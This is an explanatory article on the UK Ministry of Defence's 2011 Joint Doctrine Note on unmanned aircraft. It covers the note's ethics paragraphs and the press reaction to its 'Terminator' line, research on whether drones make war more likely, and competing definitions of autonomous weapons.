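# The UK's 2011 Joint Doctrine Note on Unmanned Aircraft and Its Ethics Discussion

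## What was Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, and why did it make headlines?

The UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, on 30 March 2011. The paper, just over 100 pages long, covers what military drones are good for, which ones the British forces had, how they might buy more and what the technology might allow by 2030. Six paragraphs near the middle discuss moral questions: whether a country that can fight without risking its own people will go to war more readily, and what follows if machines decide whom to kill. Newspapers in Britain and abroad reported on the document in April 2011 because of those paragraphs, especially a reference to the film *The Terminator*.

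The note came from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank at Shrivenham. DCDC publishes joint doctrine, the shared principles by which the army, navy and air force operate together. Its formally endorsed works are Joint Doctrine Publications, which rank above Joint Doctrine Notes. DCDC uses notes to fill urgent gaps, so it skips much of the approval that a full publication needs. A note may record best practice or set out what DCDC calls "markers in the sand" for others to argue over.

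In the preface, DCDC said the note aimed to "energise debate within the UK". It reported broad agreement among the contributors but disclaimed any consensus, and it expected events to overtake much of the detail after about 18 months. But DCDC presented the terminology in chapter 2, which built on an earlier note of May 2010, as accepted doctrine that all three services had agreed to use. The cover also carries the words "as directed by the Chiefs of Staff". People could therefore quote the document, with some justification, as either official doctrine or a discussion paper. The campaign group Article 36, for example, relied on it and on ministers' statements in Parliament as evidence of UK policy.

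### British drones in early 2011

At that time the RAF flew five MQ-9 Reapers in Afghanistan. These American-built aircraft had a 20-metre wingspan and could stay up for 18 hours or more with four Hellfire missiles and two 500lb bombs. Crews from 39 Squadron controlled them by satellite from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. By April 2011 British Reapers had carried out 167 strikes in Afghanistan, according to a ministry figure in *Drones everywhere* (2011), a post by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones. The prime minister, David Cameron, had confirmed in December 2010 that the fleet would grow to ten. The army had three smaller types for reconnaissance, from the hand-launched Desert Hawk 3, which weighed about three kilograms, to the 450kg Hermes 450, which it leased.

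Nobody had planned this fleet as a whole. According to paragraph 101 of the note, the forces had bought or leased every drone in service as an Urgent Operational Requirement, a fast-track purchase to meet an immediate need in the field. It was unclear what would happen to the aircraft after Afghanistan and who would take charge of drone policy across the three services. The first drone to come through the regular purchasing system, the army's Watchkeeper, was due later in 2011. The ministry had drawn up a roadmap for drones in 2005 and had not updated it since. Nearly two years after the note, the security think tank BASIC, in *The UK and Armed Drones* (2013), could still find no newer one.

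Most of the note is about this disorder. Chapter 1 introduces the problem of cost. Drones were expected to be simple and cheap, but DCDC feared that both advantages would disappear as the aircraft became more complex. Chapter 2 defines terms and sorts drones into three classes by weight. Chapter 3 discusses when a drone is a better choice than an aircraft with a crew, starting from the old formula of "dull, dirty or dangerous" tasks. Chapter 4 covers British programmes, among them Watchkeeper, the planned Scavenger (for surveillance and attack across a whole theatre of war) and Taranis, an experimental stealth aircraft from BAE Systems. Chapter 5 covers law and ethics. Chapter 6 explains engines, sensors, bandwidth and artificial intelligence to readers who are not engineers. Chapter 7 describes imagined future wars, including one in which swarms of tiny aircraft hide inside buildings in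 a city of 38 million people.

Chapter 5 begins with fourteen paragraphs on the law. The moral and ethical discussion takes up about five pages, from paragraph 516 to 521. Paragraph 517 is about risk and the temptation to use force. Paragraphs 518 and 519 are about legitimacy: insurgents can portray an enemy who kills from a safe distance as a "cowardly bully", but a crew that has watched a place for hours, in no danger itself, may make better decisions than a pilot in a fast jet. Paragraph 520 gives the objections to machines that act without human judgement, and paragraph 521 gives the case for them. Much of the discussion consists of questions.

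DCDC named chapters 3 and 5 in the preface as key elements of the document. The conclusion hardly bears this out for chapter 5. It lists ten specific issues for the ministry to address:

- one senior official responsible for drones across defence
- an agreed roadmap
- faster procurement
- a joint centre of excellence
- a research programme that looks beyond five years
- coordination with other government departments and the emergency services
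- the upkeep of staff and equipment
- access to civilian airspace
- broader operational analysis
- more study of maritime uses

None of the ten items on the list concerns ethics. Paragraph 521 calls on the UK to "establish quickly a clear policy" on acceptable machine behaviour, but the list omits this. The table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats that follows does include ethics, with one entry under weaknesses saying that legal, ethical and moral thinking needs further development. In *UK Needs a New UAS Road Map says Ministry of Defence*, the trade site UAS Vision treated the whole document as a procurement story, which was reasonable judging by the number of pages given to each subject.

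### The "Terminator-like reality"

The general press focused on the ethics. On 17 April 2011 the Guardian ran a report by Richard Norton-Taylor and Rob Evans headlined "The Terminators: drone strikes prompt MoD to ponder ethics of killer robots". The Telegraph followed a day later with "Drone strikes herald 'Terminator-like reality', MoD warns". In *Unmanned Systems*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Elizabeth Quintana cited both as examples of "outlandish headlines". The Daily Mail also covered the story. Drone Wars UK recounted related events from the same week. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, tweeted that this was the week in which the machines of the films rise against humanity, the BBC website ran an article on drones, and President Obama approved armed Predator drones for the war in Libya.

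The phrase in the headlines, "Terminator-like reality", comes from the last sentence of paragraph 521. In it, DCDC warned that time might be running out and asked whether making policy was still possible, or whether the genie had already escaped and everyone was now on "an incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". Later accounts turned this question into a claim. The NZ Herald, drawing on the Guardian, opened its story by saying that combat robots threatened to make war more likely as militaries set out on this journey, and attributed the warning to "a report for British military chiefs". The Indian Defence Review printed "Such a scenario may lead us towards a Terminator-like reality" as a quotation from the note, but the note doesn't contain that sentence.

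The Telegraph's headline seems to combine two separate passages. The word "herald" comes from paragraph 517, where DCDC suggested that the extensive use of drones over Pakistan and Yemen "may already herald a new era". Those drones were American aircraft with human pilots. The Terminator question comes three pages later and is about machines that choose for themselves. It ends the paragraph that makes the case for such machines, a few lines after DCDC pointed out that a robot cannot hate or take revenge, so in theory "autonomy should enable more ethical and legal warfare".

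The reporters had some basis for their coverage. DCDC's question about whether it was already too late for policy was a leading one, and coming from a ministry in print, it was likely to attract attention. In paragraph 517, DCDC also stated directly that it was "essential" to consider whether drones make war more likely before they are everywhere. "Warns" is a fair description of that passage, though it doesn't suit the Terminator line.

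Newser's *Drones Could Usher in Terminator Reality*, a summary of the Guardian story, also included the ministry's statement that it had no plans for weapons that operate without human intervention, which suggests that the Guardian had printed it alongside the more alarming material. A week after the first report, Walter Pincus (2011) kept the note's tone better than most in his Washington Post article *Are drones a technological tipping point in warfare?* He wrote that the British study was "questioning whether" drones would lead decision-makers to resort to war sooner, and he also reported the views of US Air Force officers who had worked on the aircraft.

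The Terminator comparison continued after the note was no longer news. In September 2013 Channel 4 News (2013) quoted a prediction that a "Terminator 2 type world" of machines trusted to make their own decisions was "undoubtedly coming". It also reported that the ministry said it had no intention of developing such weapons.

### Responses from officers, analysts and campaigners

Military readers took the note more calmly. The RAF's journal, *Air Power Review*, reviewed it in its book pages, which do not normally cover internal ministry papers. In the review, *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, retired Group Captain Ian Shields thought the note filled "a significant void". Shields considered the comparison of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and the chapter on law and ethics its two most important parts, called the chapter the most contentious, and credited it to DCDC's legal team. Shields criticised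 the order of the chapters and the thin treatment of purely air force roles. Shields approved of DCDC raising the ethical arguments but did not say whether they were any good.

The same journal carried a longer article by a serving officer, Group Captain Clive Blount. *War at a Distance* drew on DCDC's research for the note, and long stretches match paragraphs 516 to 521 almost word for word. DCDC did not name the writer of those paragraphs, so the match shows only that the two texts have a common origin. Blount was writing after the headlines, which the article calls a "media frenzy". The article omits the note's references to the genie and the involuntary journey, and mentions a Terminator-style robot running amok only as an "unlikely" nightmare. Blount argued that officers should join the discussion because, unless they could make a convincing public case for remote weapons, British operations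 might be "unduly restrained" against an enemy with fewer scruples.

Quintana also welcomed the note as a prompt for debate in Britain and among its allies. She thought the real difficulty was aircraft that pick their own targets, but she saw little or no military interest in them because a malfunction would be a strategic disaster.

*New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues*, a post by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, welcomed the ministry's admission that drones raise serious moral questions but objected to the terms on which it proposed to discuss them. Chris Cole, who runs the group, made the objection more sharply in *Arms and the man*, published in the May issue of *Peace News*. Cole (2011) argued that although DCDC claimed to be opening a debate, there was also "a clear desire to limit and control that debate". As evidence, Cole pointed to the note's very demanding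 definition of autonomy, which no existing drone met, and to two passages that are easy to check.

Paragraph 203 covers what to call the aircraft. DCDC preferred "unmanned aircraft" inside the services but found the term unhelpful with "an uninformed audience", who might be unsure how far a person was in control and so begin to worry about weapons. It therefore suggested that "remotely piloted aircraft" might be better when talking to the media. Cole saw this as a way to avoid the word "drone" and its associations. That reading is a little too strong, because paragraph 203 does not contain the word "drone" and the recommended term is accurate for a Reaper, which is flown by a pilot. According to a footnote, the RAF already preferred the term. But DCDC was concerned with image. It was choosing a name by its effect on listeners, and it listed "Public perception issues (killer drones)" among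 the weaknesses of unmanned aircraft.

Paragraph 706 is better evidence. It appears in the chapter on future wars, in a passage about what enemies might do. Among other things, DCDC expected them to "manipulate public opinion through the media" by arguing that unmanned air power is cruel or crude. It said supporters of air power must "rigorously counter" such arguments through a "proactive and positive interpretation of international law". Cole presented this as a threat to peace campaigners, which is a stretch because the passage is about answering adversaries. But the instruction is to defeat an argument, whoever makes it, and DCDC had made a closely related one itself in paragraph 519, where it conceded that using armed drones without enough thought gives the enemy "a potent propaganda weapon". DCDC invited readers to weigh that point in chapter 5, then told them to prepare a rebuttal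 in chapter 7. Drone Wars UK later reported, on a page headed *UK Defence Select Committee announces remit of inquiry into use of drones*, that an internal ministry briefing revealed a "push to capture public opinion" on the subject.

### Withdrawal and replacement

The ministry's response to the headlines is poorly documented. According to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, the coverage "so horrified" officials that they took the note off the ministry's website and restored it only six months later, "when things had calmed down". This account is plausible but unconfirmed. It comes from a critic writing in 2017, and no second witness or explanation from the ministry is known. The note's official page, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems (JDN 2/11)* (2011), shows no gap after 30 March 2011, but it would not be expected to show one, because it is on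 GOV.UK, which opened only in October 2012. Parliament's website also holds a complete copy of the note.

The note's 18-month term ended in the autumn of 2012, and nothing replaced it. In 2015 an MP asked whether that year's defence review would address the issues the note had identified. The ministry replied with a general description of the review that did not mention the note, according to *Question to the Ministry of Defence* on the website Parallel Parliament. According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry disclosed in November 2015 that a new version would appear in July 2016. It then told MPs that the new version had to wait for a review of unmanned systems and autonomy, and promised it for early 2017.

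The note's replacement, *Unmanned aircraft systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, came out on 12 September 2017, almost six and a half years after the note and about five years after the note was meant to expire. It was a full Joint Doctrine Publication, and in it the ministry described the publication as an update that removed the 2011 note's conceptual elements. Drone Wars UK found it "bland" and wondered whether the fuss in 2011 was the reason.

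JDP 0-30.2 caused its own controversy within weeks, because one sentence referred to a British "practice" of targeting terrorist suspects outside armed conflict. The human rights charity Reprieve raised the matter, and on 11 December 2017 Stewart McDonald, the Scottish National Party's defence spokesman, wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether this was now government policy. A new version without the sentence went online on 22 December, as the Glasgow newspaper The Herald reported in *Drones used to kill terror suspects outside warzones*. In January the defence minister Mark Lancaster replied to McDonald that the September text had contained "erroneous drafting", a phrase quoted by the news site The Canary. On its own page, the ministry dates the amended version to 15 January 2018 and explains the change as making clear that the UK operates its drones in compliance with national and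 international law. The ministry has since withdrawn JDP 0-30.2 as well, in favour of its general doctrine on air power, JDP 0-30.

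## Does removing the risk to one's own side make war more likely?

In paragraph 517 of the UK Ministry of Defence note, DCDC suggested that removing the risk to one's own side might make war more likely. It argued that danger to a country's own forces helps restrain its leaders, and that drones remove this danger. Leaders may therefore turn to war "far sooner than previously", and a dispute that diplomats would once have handled may quickly grow into full-scale fighting.

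DCDC put most of this as questions, and for the first step it relied on Robert E. Lee and Carl von Clausewitz. It quoted Lee, the Confederate general, who remarked at Fredericksburg in 1862 that it is well that war is so terrible, since otherwise "we would grow too fond of it". It also cited Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, for the idea that policy keeps war from escalating to its absolute form, and itself added that risk to one's own forces helps to restrain policy. This is thin evidence, since Lee's war went on for more than two years after Fredericksburg despite being so terrible.

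DCDC then gave the opposing argument that every commander has a moral duty to reduce loss of life, including the enemy's, and that using a drone is "in itself morally justified" because it saves aircrew. It also pointed out that the popular press does not object to bomb disposal robots. The argument is sound for a commander with orders to attack, who should prefer the aircraft that puts no pilot in danger. But it does not address the worry that a politician might order an attack they would not have ordered if a pilot had to go. Bomb disposal robots are also a poor comparison, because nobody fears that making bomb disposal safer will cause it to be overused.

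### Pakistan and Yemen

DCDC's one piece of evidence was the American campaign against al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan and Yemen. DCDC stated that unmanned aircraft "exclusively" carried out the campaign even though capable crewed aircraft were available, and that the US had kept ground troops out. From this it inferred that the use of force was "totally a function of the existence of an unmanned capability".

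The premise was wrong for Yemen. A US drone killed a group of al-Qaeda suspects there in November 2002, but the next known American drone strike in the country came in May 2011, five weeks after the date of the note. In between, the US used other weapons, including a Tomahawk cruise missile carrying cluster bomblets that hit a camp at al-Majalah in the south on 17 December 2009. A Yemeni parliamentary inquiry counted 41 civilians among the dead, and Amnesty International published photographs of the missile's remains in June 2010, nine months before the note appeared. DCDC's definition of unmanned aircraft in chapter 2 excludes cruise missiles.

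Pakistan is a better example, though not a perfect one. In September 2008 American commandos landed by helicopter at Angoor Ada in South Waziristan and killed about 20 people, by Pakistani accounts. Islamabad protested furiously. A month after the note came out, another helicopter raid killed Osama bin Laden at Abbottabad, which shows that the president was willing to send people when the target mattered enough.

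The timing of the drone strikes is a bigger problem for the inference. The US had armed drones from 2001, but *Convenient Killing* (Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood, 2010), a briefing for the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, reproduces a count of nine strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and another 53 by 23 August 2010. The existence of drones cannot explain why strikes rose from two or three a year to more than one a week. Greater supply may be part of the explanation, since the Pentagon's annual drone flying hours more than tripled between 2006 and 2010. But President Bush also loosened the rules for strikes in the summer of 2008, and President Obama went further.

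The host government's attitude also mattered. Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), an essay on robotic warfare, contrasts Yemen, whose government had invited the drones, with Pakistan, whose government opposed them, at least in public. A drone has no pilot who can be captured, and drone strikes may have been the only regular attacks that Pakistan could denounce and still tolerate. If so, drones made the campaign possible by sparing Pakistan embarrassment as well as by sparing American lives.

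A fair test would compare what one government did with and without armed drones, against similar enemies and under similar rules. It would also need to separate the effect of the crew's safety from that of the drone's other advantages, such as its ability to circle for most of a day waiting for one man. A cruise missile is just as safe for the side that fires it, and President Clinton ordered dozens fired at Afghanistan and Sudan in August 1998, before anyone had armed a Predator. Cases like this and al-Majalah support DCDC's broader suspicion that leaders find it easier to use force when none of their own people can die, but they are evidence against the idea that drones in particular opened a "new era".

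Quintana shared the suspicion but gave a practical reason why it applied only within limits. Sending a machine over a border is politically easier than sending a pilot whom the enemy might parade before the world's press. But the large drones of 2011 had no defensive aids and cost around £30 million each, so nobody wanted to lose them. The US deployed Predators over Libya only after the threat from Libyan air defences had gone. Quintana therefore did not expect drones to go first into another country any time soon. If so, they made it easier to use force mainly against people who could not shoot them down. Aircraft of this type are still vulnerable. The Associated Press reported that in spring 2025 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, shot down seven Reapers in under six weeks.

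### Readiness to start using force

In paragraph 517, DCDC asked whether leaders would resort to force sooner and whether a crisis would then escalate faster, but it didn't separate the two questions. Research since 2011 suggests that drones may have opposite effects on the resort to force and on escalation.

Most experiments on the decision to start a war have tested public opinion, on the theory that voters' dislike of casualties restrains elected leaders. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and gave each a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The 12 versions of the story, each read by roughly 300 people, varied the means (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose (counterterrorism, restraining a hostile state, stopping mass killings or propping up a government). Readers supported drone strikes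 more than ground troops for all four purposes, and more than piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. The differences in average support were small, a fraction of a point on a four-point approval scale, or about as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that using drones could win majority support for a war when the public was closely divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

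Even that modest effect may be overstated. Readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may infer other things about the conflict, such as that it is too dangerous for troops, and respond to those inferences. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the experiment three times with one change, telling readers that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

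The best European evidence falls between these results. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022 about an attack on al-Qaeda bases. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for an attack by paratroopers and 4.00 for one by drones. The difference is about a ninth of a standard deviation and came mostly from Poland. When respondents were also told that no military personnel would be at risk, support rose only to 4.06. This fits poorly with paragraph 517, which treats the safety of one's own forces as the reason drones make force easier to use, although many respondents probably already knew that drones put no pilot at risk.

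Leaders, who order the strikes, may respond to drones more strongly than voters do. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has collected evidence on this for a book on drones and statecraft. Lucas Schleusener, discussing the book for the Center for International Policy, says participants in its studies accepted a higher risk of escalation when the aircraft they were sending had no crew. DCDC's first claim therefore has some support, which is stronger for officials than for voters.

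### What happens when someone shoots one down

The evidence on escalation points the other way. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the US response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost an MC-12 and the four people aboard. All three MC-12 teams proposed military strikes, while none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of the three strike plans coming from exactly those teams.

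The players' discussions show why. Those who had lost a drone made jokes, including one about where to bury the survivors. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. But one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An army colonel whose team had lost a crew announced that "The gloves are off".

There were only seven games, the players were American and mostly military, and nobody played Katunia, so the crisis had no chance to spiral. In the crewed version, the aircraft had a crew and the crew died, so the games could not separate the effects of these two changes. To do that, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US officers, who chose among five responses ranging from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a tougher response for a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed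 one, even when the pilot survived.

Real incidents show a similar pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million. The US answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". However, a state that expects no retaliation may shoot at drones more freely, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame.

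In *The Remote Revolution*, the book that Schleusener discusses, Lin-Greenberg (2025) combines the two findings, arguing that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to grow. Vercesi's (2026) report of a talk at Boston University, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, gives Lin-Greenberg's names for these tendencies, the "moral hazard effect" and the "escalation control effect". Lin-Greenberg extends the second to attacks by drones, which he considers less of an affront to the target state's honour. That claim is less secure. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops, evidently giving more weight to who had been killed than to the weapon used.

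Both sides of this debate can cite recent fighting between states. Cook (2026), in a paper for the Australian air force, argues that uncrewed long-range strikes are lowering the barriers to conflict and points to three cases from 2025: the exchange between India and Pakistan in May, the 52-day American campaign against the Houthis, and the June war of Israel and the US against Iran. But crewed aircraft played a large part in all three, which weakens them as evidence. American and Israeli pilots flew over Iran, for example, and Indian and Pakistani jets fired at each other from their own sides of the border.

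The India–Pakistan case is still the most troubling, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* argues that drones lowered the threshold for force there, made it harder to tell who was responsible and left commanders less time to decide. The fighting stopped after four days, which is compatible with either view. Drones let each government retaliate without sending pilots across the border, but they also let each government continue fighting.

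Poland is a cleaner example. In the months before Dizikes (2025) interviewed Lin-Greenberg for *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia had "frequently flown drones into NATO territory". On one night in September 2025, about twenty entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, Poland called for consultations with its allies, and no one retaliated against Russia. It is hard to imagine Russia sending twenty crewed aircraft, or the matter ending there if NATO had killed their pilots. Many of the drones in such incursions are cheap decoys or one-way weapons. DCDC defines an unmanned aircraft as "normally recoverable", which would exclude most of these, and Quintana's obstacle does not apply to them because their owners expect to lose them.

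### The right to kill without risk

DCDC also mentioned an objection that would apply even if drones did not make war more likely. According to one "school of thought", killing in war is moral only if it involves some self-sacrifice, or at least some risk to oneself. DCDC took this from *Wired for War* (2009), a book on military robots in which the American analyst P. W. Singer reports the view.

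The legal philosopher Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a force loses its permission to kill enemy soldiers when it can do so without exposing itself to danger. Enemy soldiers are mostly not guilty of anything, and many are conscripts. According to Kahn, soldiers may kill them because each side is defending itself against the other, and a force that faces no danger is not defending itself. Its work becomes more like policing, and police may use force only against people who have done wrong or threaten to. Kahn was writing after NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which the alliance lost nobody to enemy fire, so his argument was not only about drones.

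Kahn's argument may rule out too much. Snipers and artillery crews often kill people who cannot hit back, and few philosophers think they need a special excuse. A Reaper over Afghanistan was also usually protecting soldiers on the ground who were in danger, and defending others is as good a reason as defending oneself. Kahn's argument is strongest where there are no such soldiers, as in Waziristan. The police standard would require evidence there of what each target had done, which is what critics of the American campaign were asking for.

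Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, reached the opposite conclusion in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that it is wrong to order people to risk their lives for a just purpose if they could achieve it equally well without the risk. So if a mission is just and a drone can do it as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander has a duty to send the drone. Blount quoted this with approval and called the use of lawful, properly targeted drones "morally obligatory", a stronger claim than any in the note.

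Strawser replied to the fear that drones make war too easy by arguing that a present duty to protect soldiers outweighs a guess about future unjust wars. That seems right for a commander, since nobody would take away soldiers' body armour to make politicians more careful. But the duty holds only if the mission is just, and a government deciding whether to buy armed drones has to consider all the missions it may later be tempted to carry out. Strawser's argument and DCDC's worry can both be correct, because the argument applies to commanders and the worry applies to governments.

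### Legitimacy and long observation

Strawser allowed that a "strong countervailing reason" could justify putting a pilot at risk, and Blount wondered whether the wish to keep the moral high ground might become such a reason. DCDC discussed the moral high ground in paragraphs 518 and 519, on counter-insurgency, where a government and its opponents compete for popular support. It quoted the ethicist David Whetham, who holds that winning the narrative is "just as significant as winning any tactical engagement". In such a contest, being called a "cowardly bully" harms the West even if the charge is unfair.

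There was some evidence that people made the charge. Blount quoted a Pakistani protest song, reported in the New York Times, about Americans "killing people like insects". David Kilcullen, a former adviser to General David Petraeus, told Congress in 2009 that drone strikes caused anger that "coalesces the population around the extremists". Neither example separates anger at remote killing from anger at foreign bombing in general, and strikes by piloted jets would probably have caused just as much anger.

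DCDC weighed this against the quality of drone crews' decisions. According to Quintana, a drone pilot could concentrate on one task for up to eight hours. The pilot had a larger screen than a jet pilot, an image analyst on hand and time to consult headquarters. Crews served tours of about three years instead of three months and came to know the area. They could follow a suspect home and leave the arrest to the local police.

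However, long observation does not guarantee good judgement. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada watched a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours before American helicopters attacked it and killed 23 civilians. Cole and colleagues recounted that a US military inquiry found the drone operators had "downplayed" signs of civilians because they wanted the attack to go ahead. No one could check the general claim in 2011 either. Estimates for Pakistan ranged from one civilian in every three deaths to fifty civilians for each militant.

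Civilian deaths also seem to affect legitimacy at home far more than the operator's safety does. When Alparone and colleagues told respondents that drone strikes had often killed civilians, support fell by more than a point, a drop several times as large as drones' advantage over paratroopers.

### The operator at home

In paragraph 515, DCDC asked whether a Reaper operator walking through his home town after a shift is a legitimate target, and whether an attack on him by a Taliban sympathiser would be an act of war or murder.

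The law is clearer than these questions imply. In a war between states, members of the armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains are combatants because of their status, whatever they are doing. The enemy may attack them at work, asleep or on leave, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. The RAF pilot therefore remains a combatant on the way home. *The New Assassination Bureau* treats it as a commonplace of just-war writing that one may not kill soldiers on leave with their families, but this is a moral position, not a legal rule.

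Whether the killing is murder depends on the attacker. A state's soldiers are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but insurgents are not, and by 2011 the Taliban were insurgents fighting the Afghan government and its allies. In a similar English case, two men killed an off-duty soldier, Lee Rigby, in a London street in May 2013. One claimed to be a soldier of Allah, but the judge ruled that this was no defence, and the jury convicted both of murder. The CIA's drone operators are in a weaker legal position than the RAF's because they are civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities but do not gain a combatant's immunity.

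DCDC also asked whether anyone fully understood the psychological effects of fighting from a distance. Critics feared that operators would stop caring. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned of a "PlayStation mentality". The roboticist Noel Sharkey warned of moral disengagement, though Blount noted that Sharkey admitted he had little more than anecdotes. Others feared that moving between killing and family life every day would harm the crews.

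In paragraph 519, DCDC described the control cabin as "relatively stress-free". Two American studies have since measured the mental health of drone crews. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for age, deployments and earlier mental health problems, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was below the 10 to 18 per cent usual among troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of under 1 per cent in operators' medical records, which suggests that many do not report their symptoms. Earlier Air Force research had traced much of the strain on operators to long hours, changing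 shifts and too few staff.

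## What did the note mean by "autonomous", and has that definition lasted?

The arguments about riskless war concern drones that people fly. In paragraphs 520 and 521, DCDC discussed machines that make their own decisions. By its definition, no such machine existed in 2011.

The UK Ministry of Defence note defines automated and autonomous systems in paragraph 205. An automated system responds to its sensors by following rules its programmers set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses this understanding and what it perceives around it to act to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still be supervising. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

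DCDC set a stricter standard in paragraph 206. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and respond to events at least as well as a crewed aircraft, which would require a human level of situational understanding. Nobody could build such a system yet, so no drone in service or in development qualified. DCDC classed systems that followed rules without this understanding as automated. It expected manufacturers to keep calling complicated machines autonomous and told its readers not to do the same.

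A drone could therefore take off, search a valley, recognise a tank, destroy it and fly home with nobody watching, and DCDC would call it "fully automated" rather than autonomous. DCDC said the distinction mattered because autonomous aircraft have moral, ethical and legal implications. But most of the public worry is about drones like this one, and it doesn't depend on whether they are self-aware.

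### Applying the definition

A Reaper is easy to classify as partially automated because a pilot flies it, a person decides when to fire, and software helps with routine jobs.

C-RAM, the gun system that protected bases in Afghanistan, is harder to classify. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or mortar round, its computer works out the path, and in automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for a person. All of this follows fixed rules, and in paragraph 504 DCDC counted C-RAM among "fully automated weapon systems", but in paragraph 520 it gave C-RAM as an example of "autonomous weapon systems". This was presumably an understandable slip, since paragraph 520 is about people losing their place in the decision to fire, and most people would call that "autonomous".

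Some missiles cause a similar problem. The original version of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, could search for a target after launch. Its radar seeker compared echoes from the ground with stored patterns and homed in on a match, so a pilot could fire several at a column of vehicles without choosing a vehicle for each. ALARM, which the RAF used against air defences, could hang from a parachute until an enemy radar switched on. Both missiles followed rules and were therefore automated. Yet DCDC cited them in paragraph 508 to support its view that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" against distinct targets in uncluttered surroundings. If autonomy requires something like self-awareness, it is hard to see how either missile supports that view.

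DCDC did not discuss the most difficult case, a drone that finds its targets with a trained neural network. Engineers train the network to recognise a tank by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal values, often millions of them, until its answers are mostly right. They do not write the rules for recognising a tank themselves. After training, the values stay fixed, and the network calculates its answer for each camera image by multiplication and addition. In that sense it follows rules as strictly as C-RAM does. But an engineer can read every value and still not know how the network will classify a tank under a tarpaulin, or a tractor, without testing it.

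Such a drone fails half of DCDC's test for an automated system, because knowing its rules does not make its output usefully predictable. It isn't autonomous either, since it recognises shapes but cannot understand what its commander wants. Paragraph 206 would class it as automated, but only by disregarding predictability, which was the most useful part of the definition because a commander sending out a weapon needs to know what it will do more than whether it can think.

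DCDC did not keep to the definition elsewhere in the note. Its flowchart for choosing between crewed and uncrewed aircraft includes the question of whether "autonomous operation" is technically feasible, but under paragraph 206 the answer in 2011 could only be no. In chapter 6 it reproduced an American scale with ten levels of autonomy, from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms, and acknowledged in a footnote that the scale used a different definition. In paragraph 612 it predicted that automated systems would be easier to certify than self-aware systems and would eventually do broadly everything self-aware systems could, in which case nobody could tell the two apart by watching them fly.

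### Definitions in use elsewhere

The main rival definitions depend on the simpler question of whether a person chooses the target, and they do not require the weapon to understand anything. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, adopted in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross used the term for weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

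The two definitions differ over homing weapons. Under the American directive, a missile counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has chosen the target or group of targets it will attack. The Red Cross definition depends on whether the user knows which specific object the weapon will hit, and when and where. The table applies each definition to the cases above and to two kinds of drone that both sides in the Ukraine war have since used.

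| Weapon | DCDC, 2011 | US directive | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Partially automated | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| C-RAM in automatic mode | Automated (paragraph 504) or autonomous (paragraph 520) | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Autonomous |
| Original Brimstone, fired at a column the crew has chosen | Automated | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Drone whose pilot marks a target and leaves the final approach to software | Automated | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
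| Drone that searches for and selects its own targets | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous |

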